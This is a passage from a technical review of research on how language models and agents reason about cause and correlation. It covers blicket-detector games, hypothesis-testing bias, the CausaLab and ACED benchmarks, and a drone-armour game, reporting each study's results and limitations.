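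The comparison with people is also uncertain. The 2024 paper describes the ratings as similar to human results in one place and as more biased in another. The 2025 paper reports no human experiment and describes the published human results as too different in method for a fair comparison. In a typical human version, such as *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, people see one patient at a time, predict whether the patient will recover and then learn the outcome, whereas the models read a complete list.

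Carro and colleagues did find a human rate to compare with for another task in the 2024 study, in which models acted as journalists and wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. GPT-4o-mini suggested a causal link in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, but the comparison is rough because those releases reported real research. A statement in the abstract that correlation doesn't imply causation didn't reliably prevent causal headlines. GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly more of them for abstracts with that statement than for abstracts with causal wording.

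*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) gave models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment, with the causal relations stated in the prompt. In these questions, two independent causes could each produce an effect. Once the effect is known to have occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, because it's no longer needed to explain the effect. People usually adjust too little for this. Most of the models didn't share this weakness, and they followed the stated rules more strictly than the students did. A tendency to see false causes in a list of cases therefore doesn't imply poor reasoning about causes that the prompt describes.

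### When the prompt states the cause in a story

Models can still follow other cues instead of the causes stated in ordinary prose. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned causal chains into short stories and asked models whether one event caused another. One story tells its chain in reverse. It first mentions a charity fundraiser, then explains that a wine tasting made it possible, and then says that the tasting resulted from an art exhibition. The wording was clear enough that three graduate students who hadn't seen the original chains reconstructed them correctly from more than 98% of the 150 stories they read.

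GPT-4o did very well when the causes came before their effects in the text. It did much worse when the effects came first, and its accuracy then tended to fall further as the chains grew longer. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference. The model was partly inferring causation from the order of the sentences, as GPT-3 did in Hobbhahn and Lieberum's test with the coloured balls.

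Prior knowledge had a similar effect. In another story, a woman's stressful job causes her to lose sleep, which unexpectedly makes her happier. A model asked whether the job led to her happiness should answer yes, regardless of its prior knowledge about stress. Yamin and colleagues also built stories from a database of causal claims collected from the web, and separated the pairs of events that conflicted with the model's prior knowledge from those that didn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for stories made of sentences from the web.

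| | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story agrees with prior knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Story conflicts with prior knowledge | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model to write out the causal graph of the whole story, then answered each question by following the arrows in that graph. The model never saw the question together with the story. This nearly eliminated the effects of prior knowledge and reversed order. However, when GPT-4o got both its own graph and the story before answering, the improvement on the reversed stories disappeared. It could extract the right causal order from the text, but it didn't rely on that order when it saw the story again.

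Some of the gap in the table may come from the scoring. Following the arrows means always treating the first event in a chain as a cause of the last, but the web sentences don't always support that. In one story, fatigue causes accidents among workers in mines and factories, and accidents are the leading cause of injury for people up to age 34. Those sentences concern different groups, so a careful reader could accept both links without accepting that they form a chain. This can't explain the reversed-order results, where the same chains produced different answers depending on which event came first.

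Graph extraction suggests a precaution for an agent that has both a log and a trial. The agent could first write down how each dataset was produced and what the trial found, then choose an action from that summary without rereading the log. Nobody appears to have tested this when the log and the trial conflict. The narrative study used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama 3.1), so newer models may not need the precaution.

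### How well do leading models weigh evidence?

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) contains the closest test of current models. Each prompt gives a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. It also lists up to 16 results from related studies, such as the same drug's effect in other cells. The model states the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis.

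Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the higher probability to the true one about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so about 75% of the time. But their probabilities were unreliable. Igoe and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that.

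A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too low overall, as they were here. Suppose it assigns a probability of 30% to each hypothesis in a group of which 70% are true, and 10% to each in an equally large group of which 30% are true. It ranks the two groups correctly, but its Brier score is 0.31.

On average, the models adjusted their probabilities in the right direction after seeing new results, but by too much. They were worse at judging relevance. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work through the same mechanism, and too much to broad summaries across all genes, which had little bearing on the gene in question. An agent with a trial and a log also has to judge relevance, so that it gives more weight to 100 relevant rows than to 1,000 misleading ones.

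Igoe and colleagues didn't test that judgement directly. Their data come from drug experiments, gene-editing experiments and observational studies of human genetics, but each hypothesis draws on only one of these fields, so a model never has to choose between a correlation and an experiment on the same question. A direct test could use the server log and the trial from the start of this section. The prompt would have to state that a coin flip decided the restarts in the trial and that the engineers chose them in the log. Half the items would also need the labels swapped. Otherwise, a model that habitually recommended restarts would pass, just as a model that always answered "up" would have passed Xun's test.

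## Do agents run the experiments that separate cause from correlation?

An agent that takes over running the servers may have a log of past events but no results from a controlled trial. If it is allowed to restart servers freely, it can run its own trial, but it must choose the tests, work out what each result rules out and decide when it has enough evidence. Researchers study these skills in language-model agents mostly with small games in which players learn a hidden rule by intervening.

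### The blicket test

The most common of these games comes from developmental psychology. The player has a machine with a light and several objects, some of which are "blickets" (a made-up word). Under an OR rule, the light comes on when at least one blicket is on the machine. Under an AND rule, it comes on only when all the blickets are. The player puts objects on the machine, takes them off, watches the light and then says which objects are blickets. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the light, and differ only in the equation for the light.

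*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent's moves in a game with three objects, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Objects 1 and 2 are blickets and the rule is AND. If the agent knows that there is at least one blicket, it starts with 11 hypotheses. Three have a single blicket, which behaves the same way under AND and OR. The other eight combine each of the four possible sets of two or three blickets with either rule.

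| Objects on the machine | Light | Hypotheses left | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 11 | – |
| 0 | Off | 7 | 0.65 |
| 0 and 1 | Off | 4 | 0.81 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | On | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | On | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 1 |

When object 0 leaves the light off, the agent can rule out object 0 as the only blicket and the three OR rules that include it. After the second move, four hypotheses remain. Either object 2 is the only blicket, or the rule is AND and the blickets are objects 0 and 2, objects 1 and 2, or all three.

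Information gain measures how much a result reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty of a set of hypotheses with probabilities p is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the information gain is the entropy before the result minus the entropy after it. For N equally likely hypotheses the entropy is log₂ N, so the gain is

log₂(N before / N after).

A player doesn't know the result of a move in advance, so it has to choose moves by their expected information gain, which is the average gain over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Placing all three objects on the machine had an expected gain of zero because all four remaining hypotheses predicted that the light would come on. The move was still sensible because the agent could move only one object at a time, and removing object 0 or object 1 would also have had a predictable result. Adding object 2 let the agent test objects 1 and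 2 together on the next move, which split the four hypotheses in half.

The agent's first five moves were enough to determine the answer, but it made five more before stopping. The extra moves could not have taught it anything if it was considering only AND and OR rules, though it would have had a reason to check if it suspected a more unusual rule or a faulty machine.

### Poor experiments or poor conclusions?

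GX-Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in games with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The agent had up to 32 moves and could stop early. It then had to say whether each object was a blicket, and it solved the game only if every answer was right. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always makes the move with the highest expected information gain.

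The program solved every game. The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with AND rules than with OR rules, even with the best prompt for each model.

AND rules are in principle no harder than OR rules. Removing one blicket from a full machine turns the light off under an AND rule, just as adding one to an empty machine turns it on under an OR rule. A player could therefore find both blickets in any of the AND games in at most 18 moves by loading all eight objects and removing them one at a time, putting back any whose removal turns the light off. But most objects started on the floor, and a player who tests each one alone learns much less under an AND rule.

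In the eight-object games, the information agents gathered predicted their success well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The number of different combinations they tried predicted it less well, at 0.33, so choosing tests well mattered more than trying many. GPT-4o ruled out hypotheses faster than the other models, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did worse than random moves.

To separate poor experiments from poor conclusions, GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models transcripts of games played by others. Some came from GPT-4o and others from the program, whose moves had ruled out all but one hypothesis. Every model answered AND games better with the program's transcripts, so poor experiments had caused some of the failures. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, which showed that it could interpret good evidence even though it experimented poorly. GPT-4o had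 experimented better than DeepSeek-R1 but misread the results. It still did worse on AND games than on OR games, although the evidence was sufficient in both.

In one game, objects 2 and 5 were the blickets under an AND rule. GPT-4o correctly noted that object 5 alone left the light off and that the two together turned it on. It then wrongly claimed that object 2 alone had turned the light on, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket.

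A mistake by DeepSeek-R1 shows how an experiment can produce a misleading correlation. By the model's account, object 0 was on the machine at the start, objects 1 to 7 were added one at a time, and the light came on only with object 7. Taking object 7 off turned the light off, and putting it back turned it on again. The model concluded that object 7 was a blicket and object 5 was not, but both were. If that account is complete, the results fit object 7 alone, but they also fit 127 AND rules, each requiring object 7 plus a different combination of the other seven objects. The results couldn't rule these out because nobody had removed any other object while object 7 was on the machine.

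### The preference for OR rules

GX-Chen and colleagues call the models' tendency to assume OR rules a disjunctive bias, and they compared it with results from an earlier experiment on people. Players first saw examples that suggested which rule the machine followed, then saw the same machine with three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B turned the light on alone, but A and C together did. Nobody put C on the machine alone. Under an OR rule, only C can be a blicket, but a player who has just seen the machine follow an AND rule has good reason to think that A is a blicket too.

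Four-year-olds tended to infer an AND rule after seeing AND examples. Adults and most of the language models were more inclined to assume an OR rule despite those examples. Preferring OR rules would be sensible if they are more common in everyday life, but the AND examples should have weakened that preference.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models absorb the bias from text written by adults. The similarity between models and adults fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by varying the training text. They also warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms.

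They also tried a remedy in which the model writes possible rules as short Python functions, and the system rejects duplicates until it has a set number of different ones. A program treats these as equally likely, runs each function on the observations and deletes those that give the wrong result. The model has to choose moves that would eliminate as many of the remaining functions as possible. With up to 96 starting hypotheses, the agents explored better and solved eight-object AND games about as often as OR games. The model could evidently propose suitable hypotheses and tests, but the program kept track of what the results ruled out, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could do this itself.

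### Have newer models closed the gap?

In small games with reliable machines, the best newer models have largely run the experiments that separate cause from correlation. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six models test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. The table shows how many identified both the right objects and the right rule.

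| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of the AND games, compared with 67% for the adults. It averaged 10.4 tests in the games it solved, while successful adults averaged 11.2. Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the best people on AND rules. But they defined the best people as those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's result is also less certain than it would be with 24 different games, because the researchers tested only six pairs of blickets, four times each. The other models still did much better with OR rules than with AND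 rules.

Another 102 adults watched the tests that a matched participant had chosen. In the AND games, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same evidence. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. People apparently make better use of a result when it comes from a test they chose. The models that read transcripts in GX-Chen and colleagues' study, like the adults who watched, hadn't chosen the tests they saw, which may have contributed to the models' mistakes.

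*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every ordinary AND and OR game it was given without special help. These games were easier than those of GX-Chen and colleagues in two ways. The prompt named the two possible rules instead of mentioning only a hidden rule, and the agent had plenty of moves, with 75 for five objects. Five objects have only 32 combinations, and an agent can visit all of them in 31 moves by changing one object at a time, although Alderete and colleagues describe 75 moves as too few to try every combination. An agent could therefore solve these games without choosing its experiments well.

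GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and neither of these studies repeated the hardest condition from GX-Chen and colleagues, which had eight objects and 32 moves. The studies show that an AND rule is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models in a small game, but they don't show that those models experiment efficiently when there are too many combinations to try them all.

### Changing rules and unreliable machines

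Alderete and colleagues also made the game harder by changing the rule partway through without warning. At first, A and B together turned the machine on. After the agent had done this several times, the machine needed C, D and E instead. The researchers compared three versions of the agent. The first had only the task description. The second also had a plan to test single objects, test combinations, evaluate its hypotheses and verify the answer. The third had both, plus a monitor, a smaller language model that checked for signs of a rule change and, if it found any, prompted the agent to investigate.

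| | Answered before any sign of the change | Correct after seeing signs | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 7 of 50 | 22 of 30 | 35 of 50 |
| With plan | 14 of 50 | 31 of 33 | 34 of 50 |
| With plan and monitor | 3 of 50 | 41 of 43 | 45 of 50 |

The first column counts games in which the agent answered after the rule changed but before it could notice the change. The overall totals also include games in which the agent answered before the change, always correctly.

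The plan helped agents work out the new rule. In games where the agent without the plan had seen signs of the change, it gave eight wrong answers, and all eight named all five objects. An agent would reach that answer if it loaded everything, saw the light come on and never checked which objects it could remove. The monitor mainly stopped agents from answering too soon.

Answering just after the change isn't a failure of causal reasoning, though, because every result the agent had seen supported the old rule. The designers wrote the monitor's instructions knowing that the rule would change, so the monitor's message revealed part of the solution. Alderete and colleagues adopted the measure in the middle column after seeing early results, and tested only one model as the player.

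In another version of the game, the right combination turned the machine on only 70% of the time. Neither the plan nor the monitor helped. Agents succeeded in 77% of games without them, 77% with the plan and 73% with both. The monitor flagged the machine as unreliable in 77% of games, but this warning didn't improve the agents' answers.

When the machine is unreliable, a failed test only lowers the odds of a hypothesis. Suppose the agent puts A and B on the machine and the light stays off. This would happen 30% of the time even if A and B were the right combination, so the agent should multiply the odds of that hypothesis against one that predicts no light by 0.3. Three failures in a row would still happen 2.7% of the time. Servers resemble this machine more than the reliable one, since only half of the severe cases recover after a restart. An agent would therefore learn very little about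 whether restarts help by restarting one server.

### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

An agent can also waste experiments by running only tests it expects to succeed. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this form of confirmation bias with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, which was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which is consistent with the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this shows that the guess was wrong.

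Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar problems to eleven models, counting versions with and without written reasoning as separate models. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether the numbers fit the rule. Most models mainly proposed numbers that fit their current guess. Models with a higher ratio of non-fitting to fitting proposals tended to find the rule more often.

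They then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to take a feature of its last example and test the opposite. In the other, they asked it to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the models that answered directly, testing opposites helped slightly and looking for two rules hurt slightly.

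Testing opposites also helped in blicket games with AND, OR and "exactly one" rules. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 57% of the 192 games with an ordinary prompt and 86% with the opposites prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on tests it had chosen in the number game while following the opposites prompt. It then solved 77% of the blicket games with an ordinary prompt, so the training partly carried over to a different task. The same training didn't reliably help the smaller Qwen3-8B. A game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if it later gave a different answer, so the scores don't measure whether a model could identify which guess was right.

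The ratio is also an imperfect measure of good experimentation. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a test that agrees with a guess can still prove it wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that either object 1 or object 2 is enough to turn the machine on, but the machine needs both. Placing object 1 alone agrees with the guess because the agent expects the light to come on, but the light stays off, which refutes the guess. Confirmation bias in this sense therefore doesn't explain why models prefer OR rules. The ratio also doesn't always track success. When Qwen3-32B reasoned first instead of answering directly, its success in the number game rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

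### Combining records with experiments

Blicket players start without any records, unlike an agent that inherits a server log. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an environment that provides both records and experiments. Each game has a hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables, which are a crystal's resonance frequency and other properties, such as temperature. In most games, each variable is a base value plus a weighted sum of the variables that affect it. The agent reads measurements of earlier crystals and adjusts the properties of a test crystal. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal, whose other properties it can see. It also writes down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

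Adjusting a property in CausaLab isn't a standard intervention. If the agent sets X to v, the environment computes

X = v + Σ wₚ p,

where the sum covers the variables p that affect X, each with its weight wₚ. The agent changes only the base value, and the usual causes keep their influence. It is like turning up a heater in a room that the sun also warms. The prompt explains this, but the environment doesn't test whether an agent knows that do(X = x) cuts X off from its causes.

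The table shows GPT-5.2's results with six variables at a high reasoning setting. The last column is the F1 score for all the arrows in the causal graph.

| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 |
| Records and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent can predict well without recovering the mechanism. Their conclusion holds for the whole graph, but the agent with 20 records had found the part it needed to predict the frequency. Every arrow it listed was correct, and it identified all the variables that directly affect the frequency. It missed only arrows between the other properties. It could see those properties in the final crystal, so the missing arrows did not affect its prediction.

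Missing a causal effect would matter if the agent had to choose an action. Suppose radiation raises the temperature and temperature raises the frequency. An agent that knows only the second effect can predict the frequency from the temperature, but it won't expect a change in radiation to alter the frequency. Combining records with interventions taught GPT-5.2 much more about such effects, but CausaLab never requires it to choose a setting to produce a desired frequency.

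The high score with records alone is weak evidence of causal reasoning. In the standard games, the frequency doesn't affect any other property and there is no hidden confounder. An agent could therefore find the right causes of the frequency just by fitting an equation to enough records.

The low F1 scores with interventions alone are hard to interpret. In games with four variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly at least 98% of the time, yet the arrows it wrote down had F1 scores of only 0.22 to 0.32. It could hardly have made those predictions without a good equation for the frequency. Its written hypotheses may often have been missing or incomplete, in which case the scores understate what it had learned.

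The models did worse on larger graphs. With two records and a limited number of interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted 100% of frequencies correctly with three variables but only 64% with seven. The smaller GPT-5-mini fell from 90% to 16%.

GPT-5-mini struggles partly because it chooses poor experiments. When Yang and colleagues gave it a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90% with four variables and from 24% to 44% with six. This matches what GX-Chen and colleagues found in the AND games. GPT-5-mini's F1 score for the graph's arrows fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73 with four variables. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents learn more about the graph from experiments they choose themselves, but the difference is small.

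The agents also stopped too early, typically leaving about half of their interventions unused. In failed games, their final hypothesis often contradicted data they had already collected. Asking them to check their hypothesis against the data before answering raised accuracy in four-variable games from 48% to 60%. That is six more correct answers in 50 games, which could be due to chance.

### Finding causes and acting on them

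An agent that varies one object while holding the others fixed, and continues until only one explanation remains, is searching for causes. But it won't necessarily choose its actions based on their effects. In the blicket games, players only have to identify the blickets, and mistakes during the search carry no penalty. An agent in charge of servers also has to decide how to act on its findings, and any server it leaves alone for a trial may fail to recover.

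An agent can also search well by following a fixed routine. A program that tries all 32 combinations of five objects in order collects enough evidence to solve any ordinary five-object game, but the routine would not help it decide which servers to restart. Even an agent with good experimental results may not use them. Xun's small models often got the direction of an effect wrong when their prompts contained both interventional and observational records.

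An agent can also choose well without experimenting. If the log's description says that the engineers looked only at severity when deciding whether to restart a server, the agent can work out from the log that restarts help, without restarting any servers itself. Repair tasks that allow only a few experiments are a closer test, because the agent has to find the cause of a fault and then act on it.

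## Do agents choose actions by their effects?

To test whether an agent chooses actions by their effects, researchers have to let it gather evidence, make it commit to an action and score the action's effects. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this. In one, the agent repairs a failing production system, and in the other it designs drones that have to survive a mission.

### Repairing a system with 15 experiments

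In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on the repair task. In each test world, a hidden cause has reduced the output of a system such as a greenhouse, a hospital ward or a data centre. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and read 26 signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause. The others relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names are realistic, but a program assigns their roles at random, so an agent can't succeed by recalling what usually helps.

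In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day when the best rate is about 26. The wrong rate starves the plants of nutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with the yield, but only because a hidden difference between groups of plants affects temperature, moisture, and yield.

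The agent has 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, and it can run code on the results. It then recommends a fix, and the benchmark simulates that fix to find its effect on the true objective J, which the agent never sees. The expected result of a fix a is

U(a) = E[J | do(a)]

and its score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

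B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

Here ∅ means changing nothing, and a* is the best fix found in a search over changes to one, two or three controls. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9, so its regret can be at most a tenth of the available improvement. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation rate raises a typical unit's weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre, so a fix must reach about 1,005 to pass.

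The agent must also explain the fault by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that correlate with the outcome without causing it, and stating the direction of each lever's effect. Its average score on these items must reach 0.8. In a world with one lever, an agent that gets the marker and the direction right but finds only half of the misleading signals scores (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and passes. With the wrong marker, it could score at most 0.67.

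GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The top three results are averages of three runs on the same 54 worlds. Sol's runs ranged from 22% to 43%, so the gap between Sol and Astra is uncertain. If we count only whether the fix worked, Astra succeeded in about 53% of worlds, Sol in about 44% and Opus in about 38%.

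### Nine ways to miss the right fix

Each world has one of nine causal structures, designed so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing usually fails. The table shows the percentage of each model's fixes that worked.

| Structure | The difficulty | What works | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal correlates with the outcome without causing it | Acting on the setting that starts the chain | 53 | 61 | 61 |
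| Selection | The records include only some units | Comparing interventions | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Moving the lever against the correlation | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | Finding that setting and its dose | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| Surrogate trap | One control changes the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 72 | 78 | 72 |
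| Dose window | Too little and too much both fail | Testing doses on either side of the best one | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Two causes each explain part of the loss | Fixing both | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | Combining them | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating only the first subgroup, and fixing a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

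Opus attempted 60 worlds of each kind. The other two models attempted only six, three times each, so a score of 6% for either of them means one success in 18 attempts.

The server log is an example of confounded reversal. In these worlds, an agent that followed the correlation would move the lever the wrong way and fail every time. All three models often succeeded, so they weren't simply following the correlation. Opus succeeded in 38% of these worlds, compared with 53% on the confounded chain. We would expect a drop if Opus sometimes followed the correlation, but with 60 worlds in each set, the difference could also be chance.

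The worst results have little to do with confusing correlation with causation. Suppose two causes each account for half of the lost output and their effects are additive. An agent that finds and fixes only one scores B = 0.5 and fails. Chen and colleagues found that agents in worlds with two additive causes rarely recommended fixing both.

A synergy pair poses the same problem as an AND rule in the blicket games, because testing either control alone reveals little. The GPT-6 models solved at least half of these worlds, and Opus solved almost none. In hidden-subtype worlds, a test on the whole population can hide an effect completely. For example, if a treatment raises output by ten units in half the population and lowers it by ten in the other half, the average change is zero. Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy three times, but each time it left out the fix for the second cause.

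### Where investigations stop

The simulator can grade any experiment as though it were the agent's final answer, so Chen and colleagues could record how far each investigation got. The table shows the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each point on its first run.

| | Tested a lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
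|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All twelve models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Agents that ran a working fix recommended it in 95% of cases. They clearly used their experimental results, which Xun's small networks often failed to do. But this step is easy, because when an agent sets the controls itself on fresh units, the setting with the best average result is usually the best one to choose. A correlation-follower that looked only at its own experiments would make the same recommendation.

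Most failures came earlier. The GPT-6 models usually found the right levers, and their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus tested a true lever on its own in only 59% of worlds, and it often didn't test the lever in the direction that helps. In worlds with confounding or selection, the correlation can have the wrong sign, so an agent that uses it to choose which direction to test may never see the lever help.

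Sol recommended working fixes slightly more often than it ran them, so in at least three worlds it must have recommended a working fix it had never tried. It may have predicted the results of these new combinations from other experiments, which requires more than picking the best result so far, but three cases could also be lucky guesses.

Some failures came from poor record-keeping. Normally, the agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn, although it can still run code on the stored data. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the whole conversation in view:

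| | Fix worked: notes only | Fix worked: full history | Passed both checks: notes only | Passed both checks: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 65% | 41% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 52% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 52% | 17% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 33% | 4% | 19% |

Astra, Opus and Qwen repaired significantly more worlds when given the full history, so their original scores understated what they could work out from the evidence. The changes for Sol and Haiku could be due to chance. Although Opus repaired more worlds, it explained hardly any more of them.

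Opus also did better with more experiments. With 30 experiments instead of 15, it passed both checks in 30% of worlds instead of 17%. With only eight, its fixes worked in 26% of worlds instead of 39%, though that drop fell just short of statistical significance.

### When somebody has already asked the right question

In the other half of ACED, which tested 17 models, agents answer a specific question about a hidden system of 10 to 30 variables. An agent has only four turns and can request observational or interventional samples before it answers. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another, so an agent that guesses would get about half of those right. Nine of the models got at least 96% right with at least one of Chen and colleagues' agent designs.

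In a harder set of 70 tasks, agents have to give a complete list of causes or effects, or make a decision. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring between 90% and 94%. Yet Gemini almost never repaired a system. An agent can apparently answer a well-defined causal question and still fail to work out which questions to ask.

The two halves of ACED also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to this. The repair task has continuous doses and more controls to search through, and its agents must recommend a fix and explain the fault. Scores also depend on how an agent is set up. On the harder set of questions, Astra scored 77% when a single prompt let it write code, but 41% when the agent split its work into separate stages for planning, analysis and experiment design. Cautious agents also have an advantage on the list questions, because the correct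 answer to seven of the ten is an empty list.

Some decisions remained difficult even though the question stated the goal. In one, the agent had to make a clinic detect disorders earlier without increasing false positives. The right choice was an expanded test panel, which raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left false positives almost unchanged. To find it, the agent had to compare the interventions on both outcomes. Decisions with this kind of safety limit were the hardest for every agent design.

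Agents also sometimes failed after collecting adequate evidence. Chen and colleagues used a language model to check whether each turn had produced adequate evidence for the right answer. Its judgements matched a person's on 85% of 48 sampled turns. When agents had no limit on turns, those that obtained such evidence answered correctly 91% of the time. But in about a third of the failed attempts, the agent had also obtained it.

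### Ranking by correlation, then testing

The repair scores are hard to interpret mainly because a short program did about as well as Astra and better than Opus. The program ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome in one batch of observational data, tests the top three in both directions, and searches for the best dose of the best one or two. On the 54 worlds it repaired 51%, compared with Astra's average of 53%. On the full set of 540 it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus. Setting controls at random repaired 13% of the 54 worlds.

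The program uses correlations only to decide what to test, and it chooses which action to recommend by the effects it measures. In a confounded-reversal world, a lever's correlation has the wrong sign but may still be strong enough to put the lever on the shortlist. Testing the lever in both directions then shows which one helps. The program has no causal graph of the system, and neither it nor the other automatic procedures explained the faults well.

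An agent that works the same way as the program could get the same score, so success at repair isn't enough to show that an agent has a causal model. The pattern of failures doesn't distinguish Astra from the program either. The program repaired no worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and Astra repaired almost none. On the other seven structures, each repaired about two thirds of the worlds.

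The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. The program keeps every row of data, while the agents had to rely on notes and stored files. In its run with the full history, Astra repaired 65%. The people who wrote the program had also designed the worlds.

The explanation check gives some of the missing information. Astra explained the fault correctly in about four fifths of the worlds it repaired, and Opus in fewer than half. A stronger test would be to ask each agent to predict the effect of an untried combination, which an agent with a good causal model could work out but the program could not.

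### Designing drones

Survival and explanation diverge more sharply in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a game presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The agent decides how to distribute armour over the parts of a drone. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches, then submits one design for a fleet of 1,000, with a short report explaining the choice. The score is the share of the fleet that survives. In most of the 14 scenarios, the agent wins if at least 75% of the fleet survives.

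Six scenarios contain a trap involving the drone's antenna. A working antenna gives off signals that help enemies find the drone, so the best design leaves the antenna unarmoured and lets storms destroy it. The agent sees damage only on drones that survived, which tend to have broken antennas, so adding armour to the antenna looks like the obvious remedy.

The game's equations show how much harm this does. Suppose a storm does 50 points of damage, enough to destroy an unarmoured antenna. Ten points of armour would absorb 35 points of that damage and keep the antenna working. The chance of detection is P + 0.75 × 35/50 while the antenna transmits and 0.3P once it is silent, where P is a base rate. If P is 0.2, the armour raises the chance of detection from 6% to 72.5%.

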